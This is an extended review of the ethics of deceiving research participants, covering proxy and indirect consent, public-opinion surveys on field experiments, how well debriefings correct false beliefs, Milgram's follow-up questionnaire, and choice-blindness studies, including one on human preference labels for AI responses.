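Researchers could instead tell the truth to one person who knows the participant. Soble (1978), in *Deception in Social Science Research*, proposed combining this with advance agreement. As Patry describes the proposal, people join a volunteer pool, agree to take part in a certain number of experiments within a period such as a year, and choose whether to accept deception. A relative then hears the details of a particular study, assesses its dangers and decides on the volunteer's behalf (proxy consent).

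Soble did not want volunteers to know that researchers would deceive only those who had accepted deception, because knowing this would put them on their guard. Patry objects that withholding this information would deceive people about the effect of their own consent. In Patry's version, researchers warn participants that they may receive false or incomplete information, and each participant chooses the proxy.

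Proxies don't always decide as they think the participant would. Patry cites a study in which 31 percent of proxies consented to an experiment even though they thought their relative would have refused. Researchers who use proxies should therefore ask them what the participant would want, not just whether they agree.

Clarke's proposal, indirect consent, leaves the decision with the participant. Clarke imagines a trusted relative, Aunt Mabel, who hears everything about the study, considers how it is likely to affect her nephew or niece, and gives only her advice. The participant decides whether to rely on it. Clarke compares this to trusting the regulator that checks our food enough to buy products with ingredients we don't understand.

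This seems the best of the proposals for participants who have someone like Aunt Mabel, but it is laborious. A study with 400 participants could need 400 such people, all of whom would have to keep the deception secret. Clarke suggests that an institution could play a similar role by advising which types of people a study suits. It might find, for example, that Milgram's obedience experiment would benefit psychologically robust people but harm people with certain personalities. Participants would then have to know which type they are. The advice could also reveal a study's purpose. Someone who reads that a study of learning is unsuitable for people who worry about being too obedient can tell that it is really about obedience.

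Clarke accepts that indirect consent will not work outside the laboratory, because a researcher can't brief relatives of every passer-by, and concludes that researchers should either move such studies into the laboratory or not do them. That would rule out most experiments that political scientists conduct on voters without their knowledge.

### What the public and researchers think

Desposato (2018), in *Research Ethics and Public Opinion*, reports a survey of 3,000 US residents about such experiments. Almost 1,600 political scientists answered a similar survey. Respondents read descriptions of two hypothetical field experiments whose details varied at random. In one, a researcher sends voters a flyer that reminds them to floss, reminds them to vote, or tells them about a candidate's drunk-driving offense, and then observes what they do. In the other, a researcher asks businesses, home sellers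 or politicians for information. In some versions, participants had agreed to take part, and in others the researcher never asked for their consent.

Members of the public also said how they would feel if they learned they had been in the study. The table gives the share who would rather not have been in it.

| Experiment | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Flyer with a reminder to vote | 16% | 20% |
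| Flyer with a reminder to floss | 14% | 29% |
| Flyer about a candidate's drunk driving | 30% | 46% |
| Request to a business | 18% | 28% |
| Request to a home seller | 20% | 41% |

Almost a third of people would rather not be in the drunk-driving study even with consent, so part of the objection is to the study itself. But these people can decline if asked. The rest of the objection is to not being asked, and it is largest among home sellers, perhaps because a fake buyer raises their hopes.

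Public approval of a study is a poor guide to whether people want to be in it. Across the three flyers, 55 percent of the public found it at least somewhat acceptable to run the study without consent, and only 29 percent found it unacceptable. A committee that relied on those figures would miss the 46 percent who did not want to be in the drunk-driving version.

The political scientists were stricter than the public about the flyer studies without consent, rating their acceptability at an average of 3.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, against the public's 4.47. With consent, both groups averaged about 5.3. A committee of political scientists that used its own discomfort to predict the public's would therefore have overestimated it. This is some evidence against the suspicion that researchers always judge themselves leniently, although the political scientists who had run experiments were more accepting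 than their colleagues. However, the political scientists were asked only for their own opinions, not to predict anyone else's.

Neither group found the information request any more acceptable when it included a debriefing and a chance to have one's data deleted. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that promising to explain a deception later will make people accept it.

Participants may object less to milder deception. McCambridge and colleagues (2012), in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, cite research by Fisher and Fyrberg in which about 70 percent of university students took a basically utilitarian view of infringements of their rights as participants. About 30 percent might be offended, but far fewer were deeply offended. McCambridge and colleagues also note that few studies provide useful data on this.

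Surveys like Desposato's still measure what people expect to feel. To test a forecast, researchers would need to question a panel before a study and then ask the real participants the same questions after the debriefing. Without that comparison, a committee doesn't know whether panels predict too many objections or too few. Desposato has only anecdotes about how people react when they discover that they were in a field experiment. They are often very upset, as users of a Reddit forum were when they learned that researchers had secretly posted AI-written arguments there. But anecdotes can overstate how common objections are, because people who don't mind are much less likely to write to a newspaper.

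In *Are Research Ethics a Question of Public Opinion?*, Schwartz agrees that researchers should take participants' views into account but doubts that opinion surveys are the best way to do it. Desposato replied that political scientists relied on public opinion too little, not too much. Desposato has the better case when the aim is to predict whether participants would object, because that is an empirical question and asking similar people is an obvious way to answer it. But a survey can't settle whether a study is justified despite the objections.

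### How many objectors are too many

Suppose the political scientist describes her chatbot study to a panel of 60 residents, and three object. Her best estimate is that 5 percent of participants would object, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 14 percent, or about 4 to 56 people in a study of 400.

If none of the 60 objects, the true rate could still be near 5 percent. At that rate, a random panel of 60 would contain no objector about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95 to the 60th power). When nobody objects, the highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the number of people asked. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, she would need to ask about 300 people and get no objections, almost as many as she wants to study. These calculations assume that she chose the panel at random. If it consists of people who enjoy helping with research, the true rate may be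 above the calculated limit.

None of the American, British or Canadian codes gives a figure for how many objectors should stop a study. Patry mentions Veatch's proposal that 95 percent of the mock participants should be willing to take part. If none of 60 people refused, a researcher could only just be confident of meeting that standard. If one refused, the true refusal rate could easily be 7 percent, which is above the 5 percent the proposal allows.

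Whether a 95 percent threshold is sensible depends on whether it applies to consent or to later objections. It is extremely strict for consent. For every study in Desposato's survey, including those that asked for consent, at least 14 percent of people would rather not have taken part, and a large minority of the people American researchers invite into studies decline. A committee that required 95 percent willingness would have to reject a lot of completely honest research. But the threshold is lax for later objections, and Milgram's experiment would have passed easily, because only 1.3 percent of his participants expressed disapproval afterwards, according to the figure Patry quotes from Soble.

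The percentage of participants who would object also doesn't show how much they would mind. *US Research Regulations*, an editorial on consent to medical research, raises the question of where to draw the line between a majority's preferences and a minority's deeply felt values. A committee could reasonably approve a study that would mildly annoy 20 percent of participants and reject one that would seriously hurt 1 percent.

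The researcher should also find out who the objectors are. If the three people who objected to the chatbot study were the only shop owners on the panel, an estimate of 5 percent would be far too low for shop owners, and she should talk to more of them before recruiting anyone.

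## Debriefing and whether it corrects false beliefs

A debriefing has four purposes: removing the false beliefs that the researcher created, relieving any distress, accounting for the deception, and offering data withdrawal.

A researcher can achieve one aim of debriefing and fail at another. A student may accept that the psychologist invented his quiz score and still feel miserable afterward. Researchers owe an explanation even to a participant who leaves cheerful and well informed. McCambridge and colleagues argue in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* that debriefing is worth doing well even when nobody has been harmed, because the researchers infringed participants' right to informed consent and should answer for it. Participants also can't sensibly decide whether to withdraw their data until they understand from the debriefing what was false.

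Researchers also use debriefings to teach students about psychology and to find out whether anyone saw through the cover story. For a long time, they mostly assumed that debriefing would remove participants' false beliefs. *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) cites the psychologist Tesch, who pointed out in 1977 that they were expecting "magical undoing".

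### A session from start to finish

Suppose the psychologist has just timed the student on the hard puzzles. She first asks him what he thinks the study was about and whether anything seemed odd. She has to ask before revealing the deception, because people who have just learned of a trick may say they suspected it all along. His answer also helps her decide whether she can use his data. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (2012), Clark, Nash and colleagues asked people who had watched doctored videos of themselves to guess the study's aim. They replaced the one person who guessed that it had to do with false memory or doctored videos.

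Next she tells him that the score was false. She can do this gradually, as Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) did in *Unringing the bell* after telling participants a false story about getting lost in a shopping center at age five. The interviewer said that one of the four childhood events they had discussed had never happened, and asked the participant to guess which. The interviewer then explained that the research team, not the participant's parent, had made up the event.

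The psychologist has to say specifically what was false. In their 2022 review, Greene and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra in which a conventional, general debriefing did not reduce belief in false information, but an explicit one did. They advise researchers to list every false claim the participant saw and explain why it is false, if possible with the correct facts. Researchers should leave out false claims that only other participants saw, because people who don't remember a claim may start to distrust the whole debriefing. The psychologist would show the student the feedback sheet she printed in advance and tell him that she has no idea how well he really did.

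The researcher then explains why she needed the lie and asks the participant how he feels. The interviewers in the false-memory study followed a script but kept a slow pace and an understanding tone. A participant who is still upset may need to talk to someone outside the research team, so some researchers give out a trained psychologist's contact details.

Before the student leaves, the researcher should check that he has understood. Most people will say yes if she asks whether everything is clear, so it is better to have him explain in his own words what was false. The 2022 review suggests a multiple-choice question, which also works online. She asks whether she may keep his data only after this check.

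In an online study, the debriefing is mostly reduced to a page of text, and participants may close the browser before they reach it. Greene and colleagues recommend a prominent button that takes people who want to leave early straight to the debriefing. If a study has two parts, researchers can send the debriefing to everyone who finished the first part, whether or not they came back for the second.

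### Why a belief can survive its evidence

The best-known evidence that debriefing can fail comes from experiments very like the false quiz. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, studied 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had succeeded or failed regardless of their answers. Afterwards the experimenters explained thoroughly that they had chosen each result at random beforehand.

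The students' impressions of their own ability partly survived this explanation, an example of belief perseverance, in which a belief survives after the evidence for it has been shown to be false. In the second experiment, other students watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing. Ross and colleagues found that these observers' impressions survived too, so hurt pride can't fully account for the effect.

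A more likely explanation is that people look for reasons for what they have been told. A student who hears that she is bad at recognizing real despair may remember a friend whose unhappiness she failed to notice. When the experimenter withdraws the score, she still has the memory, which is true and gives her an independent reason to think she is bad at this, although she would never have thought of the friend without the false score. An observer may similarly have noticed how long she hesitated over each note.

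Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether explaining a false belief helps it survive debriefing. They gave people two invented case studies suggesting either that risk-taking makes someone a better firefighter or that it makes them a worse one, and asked some of them to write down why this might be so. Both theories are easy to explain, since a bold firefighter might reach trapped people sooner and a cautious one might avoid getting trapped. People went on believing the theory after learning that the case studies were fictitious, and the results suggested that thinking up explanations contributed to this.

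This helps explain the remedy in the 1975 experiments. Ross and colleagues gave some students a "process" debriefing, in which they discussed belief perseverance itself as well as the false feedback. This generally removed the students' mistaken beliefs about themselves. A student who knows how perseverance works has a reason to distrust the memory of her friend, or at least to notice why it came to mind.

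*When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) describes another remedy, which McFarland and colleagues tested with a similar suicide-note task. Their "revised outcome debriefing" told participants that the feedback was false and that the test did not measure anything. It worked better than a debriefing about the feedback alone, perhaps because a participant who still believes in the test can keep worrying about her real score. The psychologist can use this remedy without lying again only if her quiz is meaningless, so it would not suit questions taken from a real intelligence test.

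### Political misinformation at the end of a survey

Political misinformation is often harder to correct than a false quiz score, because it may fit what people already believe, while the score concerns an ability the student may never have thought about. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, repeated two earlier experiments that used misinformation, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one about elections. They randomly divided 1,827 participants into three groups. One group read misinformation and answered questions before the debriefing, another read it and answered after a standard debriefing, and a third read only harmless content.

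Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher in the misinformed group that answered before the debriefing than in the group that read harmless content. It was still 8.4 points higher in the misinformed group that answered after the debriefing. The 5.9-point difference between the two misinformed groups was not statistically significant.

The standard debriefing may have reduced hesitancy, but its estimated benefit has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a harm of about 1 point to a benefit of about 13. The evidence that some hesitancy remained after the debriefing is much stronger, because the interval for the remaining 8.4 points runs from about 3 to 14. If an ethics committee approved the study on the assumption that participants would leave no worse off, it was wrong.

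The election misinformation did not measurably affect the sample as a whole, so there was little to correct. Among Republicans, however, the debriefing failed on several measures. Clayton and colleagues got better results with 1,739 people and non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, which few people rely on for other beliefs or decisions.

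Clayton and colleagues then tried to improve the debriefing. Giving it sooner helped only among Democrats. In two further experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 participants, they combined early timing with a detailed fact-check and required participants to click a button affirming that they knew the researchers had shown them false information. The affirmation also contained a correction, for example that there is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory. The combined debriefing raised the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

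An improvement of that size from a page of text is remarkable, but some of it may be compliance. The median participant finished each survey in about three to six minutes, and someone who has just affirmed a sentence will probably not contradict it a minute later, whatever they privately think. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change was sincere and whether it lasted. They also tested the parts of the new debriefing together, so the fact-check might work just as well without the button.

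The button also has a disadvantage, because a participant who doubts the correction but has to affirm it may leave with the same belief and a lower opinion of researchers. In their 2022 review, Greene and colleagues warn researchers not to appear to dictate what participants believe, even when the evidence is strong.

### Fake news after a week

A later follow-up can show whether a correction lasts. For *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) recruited readers of an Irish news website in May 2020 and showed each of them four true stories about the pandemic and two of four fake ones, chosen at random. One fake story reported that people who drank a lot of coffee were less likely to have severe symptoms. Another linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for misusing Facebook data. In the debriefing, the researchers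 showed participants their two fake stories again, acknowledged inventing them, and gave correct information on each topic.

A week later, participants' average rating of how true the fake stories were had fallen from 29 to 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. The share of invented events they remembered had fallen from 12 percent to 7 percent.

Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone because they did not want to leave anybody misinformed during a pandemic. Without an undebriefed group, it is hard to know how much of the decline in belief came from the debriefing, and how much came from forgetting or from participants' wariness of researchers who had tricked them a week earlier. The random draw of stories allows a better comparison. At the follow-up, participants read all four fake stories, two of which were new to them, and rated the corrected stories slightly less true than the new ones (19 against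 22). So on average, they believed a false story they had already read and seen corrected no more than one they were seeing for the first time.

Participants who had read the fake story about vaccine complications were also, on average, no less willing to be vaccinated than those who had not. But after a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, 22 percent of participants still believed the contact-tracing app story, which had been the most convincing from the start.

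The larger weakness is that these results cover only the minority of participants who were willing to continue. Of the 4,228 people who completed the first part, 2,282 gave a valid email address, and the final analysis included 1,547 (37 percent). A reader who was furious about the fake stories would probably not have given an email address, and one who did not believe the debriefing may not have either.

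In an earlier study by Murphy and colleagues, participants who had read a fake story and been debriefed were less likely six months later to remember the invented event than newcomers who had never seen the story. That is reassuring, but Greene and Murphy note that memories fade in six months anyway, and misinformation about a vaccine can cause harm within a few days.

### Memories that remain without belief

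The shopping-center study was a harder test, because researchers spent weeks encouraging participants to remember something that had never happened. A relative, usually the mother, supplied three real events from the participant's childhood and details of a typical family shopping trip, which the researchers used to invent a story about the participant getting lost. Participants discussed all four events in two video interviews. By the end, 81 of the 123 participants said they remembered getting lost or believed it had happened.

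This was true of 17 of the 118 people who answered immediately after the debriefing, and of 12 of the 101 who answered three days later. Greene and colleagues found that clearer and more detailed memories were harder to remove. At the follow-up, only two people still both remembered and believed the event, and both seem to have been thinking of another occasion when they really had got lost.

This fall may be somewhat less impressive than it looks. In the follow-up survey, 17 percent of participants said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer, so some of the memories originally reported may have been offered out of politeness. As in the fake-news study, people who resented the deception may also have ignored the follow-up, although those who had formed a false memory or belief were about as likely to answer as the others.

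Stronger suggestion can leave more false memories after debriefing. Greene and colleagues describe a study by Oeberst and colleagues, who used guided imagery with one group of participants and praised them for every detail they produced. By the third interview, 56 percent of this group had false memories. Reminding them that memories can come from photographs or family stories, and explaining how people reconstruct memories, reduced the figure to 23 percent. A year later, when participants had long known the truth, about a quarter still remembered the false event or accepted that it had happened.

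People can also keep a memory after they stop believing it. The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him. Thirteen years after the supposed attack, he learned that she had made it up, but he could still picture the scene.

Clark and colleagues used doctored videos to produce such memories in 20 people. Participants watched a researcher perform 26 simple actions, such as saluting or clapping, and copied each one. Two days later they watched a video of the session, which the researchers had edited so that it seemed to include two more actions that the participants had never seen or copied. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake. On an eight-point scale, participants rated how strongly they believed they had performed each action and how strongly they remembered performing it.

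| Action | Belief before debriefing | Belief after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Shown only in a fake clip | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Never performed or shown | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

After the debriefing, participants believed in the fake actions no more than in actions nobody had suggested to them, but they still had stronger memories of the fake ones. They also became a little less sure of things they really had done, which may be a small side effect of learning that a video of oneself can be false.

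Remembering an event without believing it happened is usually harmless, because people tend to act on what they believe. A woman who can picture herself crying in a toy shop, but knows it never happened, has no reason to blame her mother for losing her. But if researchers follow up by asking only whether she remembers getting lost, she may truthfully say yes, and they will wrongly conclude that the debriefing failed.

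### Distress that outlasts the false belief

Conversely, people can believe the debriefing and still feel bad. Miketta and Friese tested this with Cyberball, a computer game in which participants throw a ball to two other players who are actually controlled by a script. In half of the games, the script stopped throwing the ball to the participant after the first few throws. The written debriefing explained that the other players did not exist, and participants had to confirm that they fully understood that nobody had actually excluded them, which all of them did in the first experiment.

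Across two experiments with 177 students, exclusion lowered positive mood by 0.65 standard deviations whether or not the students had read the debriefing. Negative mood was only slightly better among those who had read it. In the second experiment, 52 of the 92 students also answered a later questionnaire, half of them within about 11 hours. The students excluded by the script were still thinking about the game more, and felt worse about it, than those who had been included.

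The distress was mild. On a five-point scale of negative mood in the second experiment, the excluded students averaged 1.66 after the debriefing, compared with 1.27 for the others. But even slight distress leaves a participant worse off, and correcting his false belief did not relieve it. In earlier research, people felt bad about being left out even when they knew beforehand they were playing against a computer. Miketta and Friese suggest following the explanation with an exercise aimed at the feeling, such as asking participants to write about times when others liked and included them, but they have not yet tested this.

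### When the debriefing is the harm

For some participants, the debriefing is the first unpleasant part of the study. McCambridge and colleagues encountered this problem in online trials on students' drinking. In one, they gave 11,943 students in New Zealand the same information about alcohol, but led some to believe they were just answering two surveys and others that they were in the treatment or control group of an experiment. The researchers found that these beliefs did not affect how much the students drank, or said they drank.

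Most of these students would never have discovered the deception on their own, and the researchers worried that debriefing would harm them by revealing a violation of their rights. They found no evidence of such harm, since neither the ethics committee nor the universities received complaints. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence, because many students never read the debriefing. Half received it in the body of an email and half received a link to it. Only 24 percent of those who received a link opened it, and half of these kept the page open for less than about 36 seconds.

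In feedback on another of their studies, however, some students said that learning of a deception had made them worry about internet privacy in general, and the researchers began to consider leaving out the debriefing. Plunk and Grucza (2013), in *Public health research, deception, and distrust*, objected that the deception had caused this harm and the debriefing had only brought it to light. McCambridge, Kypri and colleagues (2014), in *Deception in Research Is Morally Problematic*, replied that the debriefing was at least part of the cause, because the students would not have been upset without it.

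The reply is correct about causes. A patient who learns that his surgeon made a mistake is also upset partly because someone told him, but few people would conclude that the hospital should keep quiet. Plunk and Grucza's argument about trust is stronger. They expect distrust to be worse if people discover a series of deceptions that researchers never disclosed. This is a serious problem for McCambridge and colleagues, who say they worry most about damage to public trust in science. Researchers publish their studies, so a student who took part in a secret experiment on drinking can read about it later in a journal.

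### How rarely researchers report what they did

Debriefing is harder to judge because researchers often don't describe it. Greene and colleagues (2022) reviewed 346 papers, published between 2016 and 2021, in which researchers had shown people misinformation that could affect their real beliefs. Only 27 percent mentioned a debriefing, and only one paper reported measuring whether the debriefing had worked. Psychologists mentioned debriefing more often than other researchers, but still in only 41 percent of their papers.

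Some researchers debrief participants without reporting it. Greene and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 87 of 281 replied. Of the respondents' papers, 37.5 percent mentioned a debriefing, but the respondents said they had given one in 73 percent of cases. The rate across the whole field is probably lower than 73 percent, because researchers who skipped the debriefing had less reason to answer a survey about ethics. About 40 percent of the 346 papers were surveys, many of which asked people whether they agreed with a list of myths. Judging by their emails, researchers who ran such surveys often did not think they were exposing anyone to misinformation.

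Other fields have the same problem. Miketta and Friese checked 39 Cyberball studies from 2021. In 33 of them, the researchers did not mention a debriefing or gave no details. Participants in the follow-up experiments described here probably received better debriefings than most study participants do, since debriefing was the subject of those experiments.

### Why some debriefings work and others fail

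Clayton and colleagues and Greene and Murphy both tested misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, but only Clayton and colleagues found that its effects outlasted a standard debriefing. The most obvious difference between the studies is what the debriefings said. Greene and Murphy showed participants each false story again and corrected it, while Clayton and colleagues tested standard debriefings, which tend to be vague and come at the very end. The misinformation also had less effect in Greene and Murphy's Irish study, where fewer than 10 percent of participants believed the story about vaccine complications even before the debriefing. That study's results also come only from people who were willing to hear from the researchers again.

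A specific correction seems to work best when the false belief isn't connected to the participant's other beliefs. Nobody needs the coffee story to be true, and once the researchers admit they made it up, participants have little reason to believe it. A false score or political claim is harder to correct if the participant has connected it with other things he believes. The researcher can retract only what she said, so she also has to warn him about the reasons he supplied himself.

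This will be difficult for the political scientist whose chatbot argues for closing the city center to cars. If the committee allowed the chatbot to make only true claims, she has no false statistics to correct. She can tell participants that the chatbot was not neutral, but its claims about air quality are still true. A participant who supports the closure after the debriefing may be showing belief perseverance or may have heard a good argument, and his questionnaire answers would look the same either way.

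## Asking participants what they think of the deception afterwards

After his obedience experiments, Stanley Milgram mailed a questionnaire to 800 of the participants. Of those who replied, 84 percent were glad to have taken part and 1.3 percent were sorry, according to The Open University. Gizmodo's *Does fake torture save real souls* reports that 15 percent were neutral. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* adds that 44 percent were "very glad", and that 64 percent said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over. If participants' later approval were enough to make a deception acceptable, it would be hard to object to Milgram's experiments, which are among the most criticized in psychology.

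Some participants never replied, but missing replies can't explain most of the approval. A later team reanalyzed 656 of the questionnaires, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims*, so at least 82 percent of the 800 answered. If the other 144 all kept quiet because they were sorry they had taken part, the share of sorry participants would rise to about 19 percent, but about 69 percent would still be glad.

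### What Milgram's participants knew when they answered

Milgram wrote in his papers that participants learned the truth at the end of each session, and The Open University credits him with being ahead of his time for this. Gina Perry, an Australian journalist and psychologist, spent four years comparing his account with the recordings and notes in Yale's archive and with former participants' memories. She found that about 600 people, three-quarters of the total, left the laboratory believing they had shocked a man (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015, *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram’s obedience experiments in introductory social psychology*). Most of them got the full story only in July 1962, almost a year later in some cases, from a report Milgram sent with the questionnaire.

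*Electric Schlock*, Pacific Standard's review of Perry's book, describes the conversations after the sessions mainly as a way of calming agitated people. Some participants seem never to have learned the truth. One man, Herb Winer, was "boiling with anger" for days, according to Brannigan, who also reviewed the book. Another, Bill Menold, went home in a terrible state and described the experiment to a neighbor, an electrician, who told him the voltages could not have been real. According to The Memory Hole, an online newsletter, Menold got official confirmation months later in a form letter.

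For most participants, the questionnaire came with the debriefing. Milgram explained in the report why he had considered the deception necessary, and he told participants that they had contributed to the first scientific efforts to understand obedience. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) studied the replies and concluded that people were happy because Milgram had convinced them they were part of a progressive enterprise. Reicher told The American Scholar that participants had been confused and even troubled until then.

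Their approval still has some value, since people may reasonably change their minds when they hear a good reason, and a good debriefing explains the reason for the lie. But the participants heard that reason only from Milgram, who had deceived them and had an interest in their accepting it. His survey measured their approval of the experiment after they had heard his case, and nobody knows how many would have approved after reading a neutral description.

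Perry also doubts that most participants fully believed the shocks were real. By her reading of Milgram's figures, only about half did, and another 24 percent had some doubts. Someone who suspected all along that the screams were fake has much less to forgive. Milgram thought that some people might have claimed disbelief afterwards to look better. The same motive could lead someone to say he was glad he had taken part.

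Milgram has defenders. Kimmel points out that Milgram took precautions to identify and reduce harm when researchers had almost no specific ethical guidance. *Ethics, Deception, and 'Those Milgram Experiments'* (2001) argues that critics of deception have trouble showing what is wrong with it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Contentious Classics*, a reviewer calls Perry's book vitriolic and an attempt to discredit Milgram as well as his research. Milgram also had a practical reason to delay telling participants the truth, since they could have told later volunteers. These are fair points about his character and circumstances, but they don't change when participants learned the truth. Griggs and Whitehead also note that another researcher, Ian Nicholson, used the same archive and concluded that Milgram had misrepresented his debriefing.

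### What later surveys found

In the best-known later survey, *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* (1983), Smith and Richardson asked 464 undergraduates who had taken part in psychology experiments that academic quarter to rate the harms and benefits, the debriefing and the experimenters' behavior. Students who had been in deceptive experiments rated their experience more positively than those who had not. Among students who felt that an experiment had harmed them, effective debriefing seemed to remove the bad effects. But the same students rated both the harm and the debriefing, so some may have rated the debriefing highly because they were no longer upset.

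The psychologist Rubin objected that the survey contained less favorable results. *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002) reports that 20 percent of the students said they had been in experiments that caused strong negative reactions, such as feeling humiliated, very angry or very wrongly deceived. These students were more likely to have been in a deceptive study. *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception. Reply to Rubin* (1985) answered that the survey measured students' overall view of their research experiences, not the effects of particular manipulations. That is a reasonable defense of the survey, but it also means that the survey can't show that students accepted any particular lie.

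Deceptive experiments may simply be more entertaining. Ortmann and Hertwig mention a study of conformity in which deceived participants were less bored than the others, though they felt more tension and thought less of the research. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Ethical Concerns in Social Psychological Research* describes participants whom researchers had insulted as part of an experiment, and who said they learned more and had a better time than the control group. But in a study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, deceived participants called the experiment worthless and would not have recommended it to a friend.

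These results are less contradictory than they seem, because the lies varied widely in seriousness. The way researchers asked also mattered. In 1985, Aitkenhead and Dordoy put some people through an experiment with minor deceptions and had others imagine being in it. Those who took part were mostly positive and tolerated deception, physical discomfort and inconsiderate treatment, unlike those who only imagined it. There is little evidence on whether consultation panels predict too many objections, but this study suggests they do, at least when the deception is mild.

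The psychologist Christensen went further in a 1988 review and concluded that participants do not seem to mind being misled. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, point out that he left out his own study from a decade earlier, which found that people who knew they had been in a manipulative experiment tried to resist manipulation in later ones. Participants can forgive a researcher and still be more careful next time. According to *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Epley and Huff found in 1998 that deceived participants expected to be more suspicious in future studies, as Krupat and Garonzik had found in 1994.

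*Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) reports a larger and more recent survey of 1,209 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only 11 percent said they had never experienced deception in a study there. Asked whether researchers should be allowed to give a false purpose for a study, 78 percent agreed.

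The workers could also earn money by correctly guessing what their peers thought, and they put their peers' approval at only 54 percent. They may have been more willing to attribute reservations to other people than to admit their own. But they may also have misjudged their peers. They expected much more cheating in a die-rolling task than actually occurred, so I would not be surprised if they were too pessimistic here too.

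Their concern also depended on the type of deception. They worried least about being told a false purpose and related studies that researchers present as unrelated, and most about false feedback on themselves and secret measurements such as filming. So a psychologist who plans to give a student a false quiz score can't rely on the 78 percent.

Most of the workers reported or expected no change in their trust in researchers or in science. But 31 percent of the 132 who had never experienced deception expected to lose trust in researchers. This group probably resembles the general public more than the others do.

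### Why approval may mislead

Participants often give their opinion to the research team that has just deceived them. In *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, researchers observed whether people would step in when they saw signs leading up to a sexual assault, and then revealed the deception in an interview. One participant said, "It's a study worth doing. Congratulations". Another thanked the interviewer and said it had been fun. Both may well have meant it, but anyone who was upset would have had to tell the interviewer in person. People also hide facts that are more awkward to admit. When an accomplice of Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini gave participants the answer to a task, only 1 of 81 admitted it to the experimenter afterwards.

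By the time researchers ask for his opinion, a participant has spent an hour on the study and perhaps done something unpleasant. He can't get the hour back, but he can decide that it was worthwhile. One of Milgram's participants hoped that "my efforts, and cooperation have been somewhat useful". He may have written this out of a sincere interest in science, or because it would be painful to think he had given the shocks for nothing.

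Embarrassment could also increase approval, because a participant who complains about a trick has to admit that he fell for it. It is easier to say that he didn't mind, or that he suspected something all along. The evidence that participants falsely claim suspicion is weaker than psychologists often assume. In *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, participants did not report more suspicion when the researchers admitted the deception before asking. This study did not test whether embarrassed people overstate their approval, which remains plausible but uncertain.

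The most aggrieved participants may not answer, as in the fake-news study. Rahwan and colleagues describe an experiment by Jamison and colleagues in which only about 55 percent of participants came back after the first part. There was weak evidence that women were less likely to return if the researchers had deceived them. In a separate survey, mostly of American students, 25 percent said they would be less willing to take part in future experiments if they knew that researchers had deceived them. A survey of Mechanical Turk workers has the same problem, because it misses anyone who left the website in disgust.

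Participants can sincerely say they are glad they took part in a study and still object to the deception. A student in the quiz study may have enjoyed the puzzles, needed the $15 or liked the psychologist, but still think she should not have lied about his score. Milgram asked people whether they were glad to have been in his experiment, so the 84 percent who said they were may include many who disliked the deception. Some participants may also suspect that the debriefing is another trick, as Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out, and so judge the study without believing they have been told the truth about it.

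### Defending a choice one never made

Participants may hide their opinion of the deception out of politeness or embarrassment, but experiments on choice blindness suggest that people sometimes don't know what they really think. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

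In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with feedback on AI responses. AI developers commonly show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to train their models. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses. After some of the choices, Wu showed them only one response on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected.

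Participants did not point out 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One pair of responses explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that mentioned the planet Venus, but after the swap saw the other one, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this response for its "specific and accurate information" and repeated its claim about how bright Lucifer is in the night sky.

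The 91 percent probably overstates how often people were unaware. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response was not the one they had selected. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. Nine people who had not challenged any of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed earlier and not objected, or worked it out only when asked. The sample is also effectively smaller than 200 swaps, because all 18 detections came from 11 people.

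The participants also had little reason to care which of two short texts about Lucifer was better. People noticed many more of the changes, between a third and a half, when researchers secretly reversed their answers to moral and political questions, but many still defended the reversed position. In other experiments Wu cites, people carried false preferences for faces into later choices, and having their political answers reversed shifted their voting intentions.

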